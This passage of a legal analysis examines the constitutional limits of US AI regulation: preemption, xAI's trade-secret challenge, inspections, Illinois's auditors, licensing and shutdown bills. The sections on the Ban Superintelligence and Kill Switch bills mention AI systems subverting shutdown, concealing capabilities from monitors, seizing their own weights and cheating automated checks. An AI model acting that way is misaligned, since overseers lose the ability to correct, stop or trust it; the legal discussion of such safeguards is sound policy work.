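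The federal proposals would displace state law in different ways. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would override only state laws that conflict with its own provisions. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal AI centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung believes agencies could then occupy the whole field, but voluntary advice is a poor basis for preemption. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop a family from suing an engine maker for failing to install one.

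The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft on June 4, 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would preserve state laws of general application and laws on what happens after deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of AI products.

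Negligence law would therefore survive, as would most rules on hiring or lending tools. A rule against starting to train a dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047's first draft, would not survive. SB 53 falls between these cases. The reports it requires on newly released models concern products on offer, but the safety frameworks it requires also describe how a company tests and secures models before release. A developer would argue that this requirement targets development, while California would argue that it applies because the company offers models to the public. Anthropic, which would have to comply with both sets of rules, wants courts to resolve such doubts in favour of the states.

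The draft met immediate opposition. House Democrats' AI commission said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States were also still legislating, and two days before the draft's release, Connecticut's governor signed a law that covers frontier models among many other subjects.

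In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill with stronger federal provisions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies would gain a single national rule but face a broader duty than SB 53 imposes.

### The anti-commandeering rule

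Congress has ample power over the AI industry because frontier models are products in a national market. But it may use that power only to regulate the industry itself, not to give orders to the states. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which arose because New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting and a 1992 federal law forbade states to authorise it. The Court struck down the federal law because it told state legislatures what laws they could pass. The Court held that it made no difference whether Congress prohibited state legislation or required it.

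Congress can still preempt state law, even though every preemption clause stops states from doing something. The Court explained that such a clause is valid if it rests on one of Congress's listed powers and is best read as regulating private parties. The 1978 statute that deregulated airlines is worded as a ban on states enacting or enforcing laws on fares, routes or services, but the Court read it as giving airlines a right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal rules. The betting law, by contrast, gave nobody a right to take bets, and it did not make betting a federal crime.

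The Obernolte–Trahan draft could pass this test if a court read its three-year bar as giving developers a right to build models subject only to the draft's federal duties. Congress could make that reading more likely by stating the right in the text, for instance by providing that a developer may train a model subject only to the Act and to state laws of general application. It should avoid telling legislatures to repeal anything. It also could not require state officials to carry out the federal audits, because the Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers.

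A moratorium with no federal duties, like the House's 2025 version, is easier to attack because it looks more like an order to the states. But Congress has had a similar ban in place since 1998, which bars state taxes on internet access and does not replace them with a federal tax. A moratorium written as a right of developers would probably survive too, since *Murphy* requires Congress to regulate private parties but sets no minimum level of regulation.

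## Trade secrets, inspections and outside auditors

Even if Congress lets states regulate AI, a state that wants to examine a developer's business must respect the developer's property and privacy. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. Both amendments bind the states and protect companies as well as people.

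### When disclosure takes property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact recipe for a soft drink can qualify, but the fact that the drink contains sugar cannot. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets as property. Unlike most property, a trade secret is permanently destroyed by publication.

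Some government actions automatically count as takings, or are takings *per se*. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had to pay farm owners for giving union organisers a right to enter their land, however good the state's reasons were. Courts judge most other rules by three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. In that case, the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of the station. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

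For trade secrets, the owner's expectations matter most. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data. The Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What federal law provided at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
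|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit promise to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could disclose the data | No, because Monsanto accepted this in exchange for registration |

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the main obstacle to arguing that a state can demand any trade secret as a condition of selling there, as long as it gives notice. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists. The state argued that the companies accepted this by choosing to sell in Massachusetts. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for the companies. According to the lead opinion, permission to keep selling a lawful product is not a special benefit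 that the state can offer in exchange for a trade secret.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court said *Monsanto* was different because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A state could argue that a frontier model is closer to a pesticide, though the comparison fits a law on catastrophic risk better than one that covers every chatbot.

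*Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919) favours the states. Kansas required a syrup's label to give the percentage of each ingredient, and the company objected that its formula was a trade secret. The Court upheld the rule because sellers have no constitutional right to withhold fair information about what they are selling.

### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI says that its choice of datasets, and the way it uses them, are secrets that AB 2013 would destroy. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it describes details about its datasets as "highly valuable — and kept secret". The law has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out. The company argues that the law is a *per se* taking and, failing that, a taking under the *Penn Central* factors.

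Whichever theory it uses, xAI must first show that a "high-level summary" would reveal a secret. Hattingh imagines that the company has invented a better way to filter data. It could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology add that developers need not hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from others. This objection is less convincing, because a selection of public material can be a trade secret if competitors do not know what is in it.

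Judge Bernal accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI unlikely to win because of its "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI had argued that differences between datasets matter to competition, but PPC Land reports that it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. The judge also refused an injunction on the speech and vagueness claims.

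xAI could fix this without giving its secrets away, because courts routinely let companies describe trade secrets in sealed filings. It would then have to overcome *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-pricing case, in which the Ninth Circuit also rejected a takings claim. Oregon could publish drug companies' trade secrets if it found that the public interest required this. The court refused to treat that as a *per se* taking and held that companies in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect their secrets to stay confidential.

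X.AI disputes both steps in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*. It quotes Judge Bruce Selya, who wrote in a separate opinion in *Reilly* that he saw "no principled reason" to exclude trade secrets from the *per se* rule. A secret is valuable because its owner can keep others out, as a farmer can with land. Hattingh knows of no company that has won on this theory.

xAI also argues that Monsanto's expectations counted even though pesticides were highly regulated. Those expectations counted only for the years in which a statute promised secrecy. For the years before 1972, the Court treated long public concern and heavy regulation as reasons to expect disclosure. But California's argument also goes too far. The state told the trial court that xAI should have expected closer regulation even though generative AI is new. On that reasoning, companies in a new industry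 would have no more protection than drug makers, which have been subject to detailed rules for decades.

The best approach is probably to separate the datasets by date, as the Court did in *Monsanto*. Musk launched xAI in 2023, before California passed AB 2013, but the law also covers systems that companies had already released. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that this backward reach could strengthen the claim. xAI had notice of the law when it assembled datasets after Newsom signed it in September 2024, but not when it assembled earlier ones. Even for the earlier datasets, it had no promise of secrecy like the one Monsanto received. General trade-secret law protects a company against theft by rivals but doesn't assure it that the state will never require disclosure. The claim is therefore strongest for the data behind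 the first Grok models, although competitors presumably want that data least by now.

Even if xAI won its takings claim, a court might not block the law. The Takings Clause forbids taking property without compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should generally not block a taking when the owner can sue for payment. xAI could respond that the First Circuit did block the Massachusetts law.

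PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade group, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether firms in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. If the Court took the case and ruled for PhRMA, xAI would have a better argument about its older data, but it would still have to show what the summary reveals.

### What redaction costs

SB 53 avoids most of this dispute by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the RAISE Act likewise exempts trade secrets from disclosure. A company that is allowed to keep its secret has little basis for claiming that the state destroyed it. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve. They also help explain why, according to Transformer, a ruling for xAI on property grounds would threaten other AI laws less than a ruling on speech grounds.

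The drawback of allowing redactions is that the developer decides, at least at first, what the public may read. Suppose a company states in its framework that it will delay a model that scores above a certain level on a certain test of biological skill. An outside scientist would need the name of the test and the cutoff score to judge that promise, but those are also the details the company can most plausibly call a trade secret or a security risk. If both are redacted, readers learn only that the company will delay some models in some circumstances.

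Nobody has to review the redactions when the company makes them, though an investigator could check them later because the company has to keep the full text. A 1986 federal statute on hazardous chemicals has a better system. A company that withholds a chemical's identity from its public reports must justify its trade secret claim to the EPA. Members of the public can ask the agency to review the claim, and a doctor treating an exposed patient can obtain the chemical's name. An AI law could similarly have a state office review contested redactions and let qualified researchers read the full text under a duty of confidentiality. The text would remain secret because only a small group bound by that duty would see it, so the disclosure should raise little difficulty under the Takings Clause.

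### Searches of AI companies

A duty to submit documents does not let officials check whether the documents are accurate. To check, a state may want to run its own tests on a model or read the records that show how much computing power was used to develop it. Both would normally count as searches.

Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter areas of a business that are closed to the public. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with a business owner who had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. But an inspector can get this kind of warrant without suspecting a violation, by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral plan, such as a rota based on accident rates.

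The exception for closely regulated industries comes from cases about businesses such as liquor and gun dealers. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers walked into a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, asked for records the owner did not have, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such an industry without a warrant:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business
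- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work
- the statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception narrow. Los Angeles made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It said hotels did not qualify because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

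A state would argue that frontier AI poses such a risk, and its own findings about biological weapons and cyberattacks would support that argument. But the frontier laws are new and mostly require paperwork, and no state licenses AI developers, so courts probably would not treat AI development as closely regulated today. That could change if legislatures added licences and detailed operating rules.

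Even then, a state would have to show that requiring warrants would defeat the purpose of its inspections. Surprise matters at a junkyard because a thief can sell a stolen gearbox overnight. A developer could delete a log just as quickly, but *Patel* suggests that a court could order the developer to preserve its weights and records until the court ruled. The decision allows officers who fear tampering to guard a hotel's register while a judge considers the owner's objection.

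A law might also require cloud companies to report customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. This looks similar to the rule the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), which required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month, because the law demanded so much data without any suspicion or review. A high threshold would help a compute-reporting law by limiting the reports to a few very large customers.

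A bill that gives officials these powers should name the models and records they may examine and require them to choose companies either on stated grounds or by a neutral schedule. Most importantly, it should let a company ask a judge to narrow the demand before penalties begin. An exception for real emergencies, such as a model spreading outside its developer's control, would be consistent with existing law. The bill should also require officials to test models on the developer's own machines where possible, because a government copy of the weights would be a target for thieves, and its loss could give the developer a takings claim.

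### Illinois's outside auditors

In SB 315, Illinois chose private auditors over state inspectors. Governor Pritzker signed the bill in early July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The developer picks the auditor. Akerman explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier AI safety and may not share a financial interest with the developer. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, identifies any material deviations, and makes recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted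 copy of the report and to send copies to the Attorney General and the state's Emergency Management Agency.

An outside audit partly makes up for redaction, because at least one outsider reads the full text. But the audit measures compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The choice of auditor is also a problem, as it is in accounting, where firms depend on fees from the companies they check. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. A ban on shared financial interests does not address an auditor's wish to be hired again the next year.

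OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade groups opposed it. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, complained of "untested auditors" and a system that was "all liability and no standards". Its partners have an obvious interest, but the complaint has some force because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and, as Akerman observes, AI safety has no broadly recognised certification standards yet. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, pointed to a growing field that includes large international accounting firms. If the field does not mature by 2028, a developer could fairly argue that it had no clear way to tell which auditors were competent.

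A state cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by using private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. Illinois is still in a better position than Los Angeles was in *Patel*, because the developer chooses the auditor and can negotiate the terms, and the state must go to court to penalise a refusal. The law would be even easier to defend if it let a developer challenge a particular demand before risking a fine.

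A different objection is that the state has handed public power to a private body. The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where Congress had let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court found this especially offensive because the private rule-makers' interests were often opposed to those of the businesses they governed. Private bodies may still advise the government. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let a private company help calculate the fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies because the federal agency kept the final decision.

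Those cases concerned Congress, but due process also limits the states. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Court struck down a Seattle rule under which a home for poor elderly people could open only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed. The neighbours could refuse for any reason, and no official could overrule them. State constitutions can be stricter. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation, run by cotton growers to fight the boll weevil, partly because it could set charges that growers had to pay.

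SB 315 gives auditors much less power than this. They write no rules and impose no fines, and a bad report has no legal effect until the Attorney General persuades a court that the developer broke the law. A challenge on this ground should fail. It would be stronger if a developer could not release a model without an auditor's approval, or if a certificate gave the developer immunity from lawsuits, as early versions of California's SB 813 partly did. The legislature would then need to state the standard the auditor must apply and let a public official review the auditor's decision.

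### Fines and the right to a jury

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits who can decide whether a developer must pay a penalty for breaking one of these laws when a federal agency seeks it. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for misleading investors. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in "suits at common law". The penalty was meant to punish him, a kind of remedy that common-law courts used to award, and the charge closely resembled the old claim of fraud.

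The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allows an agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, because those rules had no counterpart in the common law. A federal AI agency could rely on that case if it fined a developer for failing to file an incident report. A fine for lack of reasonable care would closely resemble a negligence claim, so *Jarkesy* would probably require a jury. Congress could avoid the question by requiring the agency to sue in court, where under *Tull v. United States* (1987) a jury decides liability and the judge sets the penalty.

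State proceedings are different because the Seventh Amendment is one of the few parts of the Bill of Rights that the Supreme Court has never applied to the states. The Court refused to do so in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railroad v. Bombolis* (1916). State constitutions have their own jury guarantees, which courts can read more narrowly. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a company has no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which California would probably use to enforce AB 2013. A judge alone could therefore decide whether xAI's summary of its training data was detailed enough and, if it wasn't, how much the company owed.

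## Federal bans, licences and shutdown orders

Congress very likely has the power to regulate AI development, and even to ban some of it. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate goods and services that cross state lines, along with economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid patients in California to grow and use marijuana at home, even though they sold none of it, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips and electricity has a much weaker argument against federal regulation than those patients had, even if it never releases its model.

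Congress's power over interstate commerce has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. A hobbyist who trains a model might cite that case. Congress responded to *Lopez* by requiring prosecutors to prove that the gun had moved in interstate commerce, and appeals courts upheld the new version. An AI statute could include a similar requirement for chips or cloud services.

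The harder constitutional limits on a federal AI law concern how much Congress may leave to an agency and what rights developers and their users have.

### What Congress has to spell out

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law only if it supplies an "intelligible principle", which means making clear the policy the agency should pursue and the boundaries of its power. This test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for failing it only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers objected that Congress had set no cap on the fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it was enough for Congress to require fees "sufficient" for subsidies it had described in some detail. A statute that let an agency refuse any AI model "in the public interest" might pass, but one that listed the harms to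 prevent and the models it covered would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked this authorisation when it relied on a clause about the "best system of emission reduction" to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a federal system for approving AI models would raise a major question, and they conclude that no agency has the authority to create one today. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, and critics thought even that order stretched the Act too far.

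In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download. The major questions doctrine mainly limits agencies that rely on old statutes. Congress can satisfy the doctrine by expressly granting the power in a new statute.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a rule that made fishing companies pay for government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to end its practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term or choose a threshold, and a court then checks mainly that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

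If a developer challenges an entire rule before anyone enforces it, the government may have an easier test to meet. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a federal rule on gun-building kits because at least some kits clearly fell within the statute. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025) calls this standard "impossibly deferential" and reports that government lawyers have begun to rely on it.

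| Doctrine | What a court asks | What an AI statute should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Did Congress set a policy and boundaries? | The harms to prevent, the models covered and the standard for approval |
| Major questions | Did Congress clearly grant a power this large? | An express power to refuse a release or order a shutdown |
| *Loper Bright* | Is the agency's reading of the law the best one? | Express authority to define named technical terms within set limits |

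### Is a licence to release a model a licence to speak?

A clear statute can still violate the First Amendment. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it, is unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a trial judge found that the government had met this burden for a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher expect a law classifying AI research as secret to face the same test, because it would stop scientists from publishing their findings.

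Licensing systems can be constitutional if they contain enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court reversed his conviction because the law did not protect film-makers against delay. A censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The censor may hold the film back only briefly while a judge decides. Courts relax these requirements for permits that do not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks because it had clear standards and allowed appeals to a court.

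Supporters of licensing AI compare it to the approval of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which isn't considered censorship. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a rule on releasing weights regulates what the weights do, because weights generally express nothing. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech", because companies build them out of human expression. If that is right, the comparison with drugs fails, because regulating a drug doesn't suppress a message.

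Whether testing a model is more like inspecting an aircraft or censoring a film depends on the test. Checking whether a model can break into a computer network is similar to an aircraft inspection, but reading its answers about viruses and deciding which ones the public may see is closer to film censorship. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) supports treating agents as machines. A federal appeals court let the government require registration from the seller of a program that told customers when to trade currency futures, because customers were supposed to follow its signals without thinking.

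The choice of comparison has a large practical effect because it determines who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, and a standard review takes about ten months. Under *Freedman*, the government must justify a refusal quickly. Whoever bears the burden will often lose when nobody can reliably estimate a model's risk.

Mark and Scher want developers to make a safety case before they begin development, yet they list a burden on the government among the safeguards a licence needs. They do not fully resolve this conflict. The two requirements could work together if developers had to submit test results and the agency had to defend any refusal in court. But the government would then lose some close cases, and a dangerous model might reach the public as a result.

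Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice, because requiring the regulator to meet fixed deadlines and give written reasons would slow it a little, but if either requirement were missing, a court that decided weights are speech could strike down the whole system.

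### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most ambitious federal bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

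The commerce power very likely covers these measures, and the major questions doctrine is no obstacle if Congress itself enacts the ban and clearly gives the department its powers. The weak point is the definition of superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar apply the term to any system that can think at least as well as humans across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

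A developer could not easily tell where that line falls. The summary leaves unclear whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field, and how many tasks make a broad range. Current models already outperform most people at mathematics and programming, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers them. The phrase about easy modification adds to the uncertainty, because a developer would have to predict what other people could do with its model. Courts demand the most precision from criminal laws, and a developer who guessed wrong could face a 20-year sentence.

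The ban also extends to systems with "precursor" traits. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes an example from Sanders's office, "subverting shutdown commands". Engineers can observe whether a model obeys a command to stop, so the example is clearer in that respect than the main definition. But the bill's sponsors speak of "abilities", and almost any model that can edit files on the computer it runs on can disable its own off switch. A test based on ability would therefore cover ordinary programming tools. If the trait covers only what a model tends to do, a developer needs to know how often is too often. A model that did not obey three shutdown commands in 10,000 test runs might have the trait, or it might have misread the commands.

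Defenders of the ban could cite *Nash v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court allowed criminal punishment under a standard that required a jury to judge a matter of degree. A system that could overthrow the government would also fall within the ban on any reading, which makes it hard to strike down the whole law in advance. These arguments might preserve the ban in clear cases, but they would not protect a prosecution over a borderline model.

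Congress could fix much of the problem by letting the department specify the tests and scores that count, and by punishing only developers that knowingly cross a published threshold. *Touby v. United States* (1991) supports such delegation. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs when an imminent danger to public safety required it, even though people went to prison for dealing in drugs that Congress had never named. A knowledge requirement also matters because a developer may not discover a trait until after training. The crime should begin when the developer learns of the trait and fails to report it or carries on anyway.

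The pause could also last indefinitely, because it would end only when the new department was running and had set its rules. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by appointing nobody. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, an indefinite wait for permission would violate *Freedman*. A fixed end date would reduce this risk, and Congress could extend the pause if the rules were late.

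### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, is narrower. It covers AI systems whose computing power cost over $100 million, offered by companies that, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would require these companies to be able to stop a system, cut off particular users and shut the system down entirely, and to report incidents within 15 days.

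If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism
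- a loss-of-control scenario

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill plainly grants the power to order a shutdown, so the major questions doctrine should cause little trouble. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is more of a problem, because it covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives serious examples, such as a model that gains access to its own weights without permission, but it introduces them with "including", so the definition is not limited to cases like these. A programming assistant that cheats to pass an automated check is also pursuing an unintended goal. On a literal reading, nearly every large AI system has had a covered incident, so the Secretary could choose which companies to shut down.

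The government would reply that the order must be proportionate to the incident, so cheating on a check could not justify closing a service. That reply has some merit. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what "loss-of-control" means, and it would probably read the general words in light of the examples. But the ruling might come weeks after the shutdown. As written, the bill allows an order once an incident "has occurred", even if the company has already fixed the fault. The bill would be safer if it limited the "loss-of-control" category to the listed examples and required the Secretary to find a continuing or imminent danger.

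The Secretary could also rewrite the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and the need to cover work relevant to national security, but it also lets the Secretary consider anything else he or she thinks relevant. *Consumers' Research* suggests that this delegation would be constitutional. Congress could remove most of the doubt by limiting how far the Secretary may lower the thresholds.

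A shutdown order also stops users from getting answers, so it could be challenged as a prior restraint. The best precedent for the government is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had closed a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem because the closure had nothing to do with books. An order to stop a model that is attacking a power company resembles that closure, but an order prompted by output critical of the president would not. Congress could add a clause forbidding orders based on the opinions in a system's output.

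### Notice and hearing in an emergency

Due process ordinarily requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away property, which includes a company's use of its own product. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): how much the owner stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how much other safeguards would reduce that risk, and what the government needs.

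Officials may act before holding a hearing when waiting would defeat the purpose. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy allegedly rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The case for speed is stronger when a model is copying itself onto other computers, and an order to stop it does less permanent damage to the owner than destroying goods, since the bill requires the company to preserve the weights.

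If the government acts before holding a hearing, it must hold one promptly afterwards. The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law let inspectors order a mine to stop work at once if it posed an imminent danger to the public or the environment. The Court upheld this power, noting that the law set standards for the orders and that an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but ruled for the trainer because the law did not assure him a prompt one afterwards.

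Lieu's bill falls between these cases. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary must answer within five days, but silence counts as a refusal. A company could therefore be shut down for a week and receive no explanation. The smallest covered company, with revenue of $500 million a year, would lose about $10 million in sales that week, and customers such as hospitals might suffer more. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not forbid the court to suspend the order, but it sets no deadline for a decision and does not provide for a hearing with witness testimony.

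A court would probably uphold the initial shutdown in a real emergency but object to what follows. Congress could meet this objection by requiring written reasons with the order, a hearing before an official who took no part in issuing it, and an expiry date unless the government proves a continuing danger. Congress should also stop the daily fines from accumulating while a court considers a prompt request to suspend the order. The bill requires a hearing before the Secretary imposes a fine, but a company that disobeyed for a week because it thought the order unlawful would still risk $140 million. The Supreme Court said in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties may not be so severe that they deter people from going to court.

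### Pre-release access and the order against Anthropic

Meanwhile, the executive branch has acted without a new statute. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which calls for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the president would need an existing or new statute to impose such requirements, and that courts would quickly block them otherwise.

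Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic turned off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. The department later withdrew the controls, and the models returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

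On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, much as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had in June.

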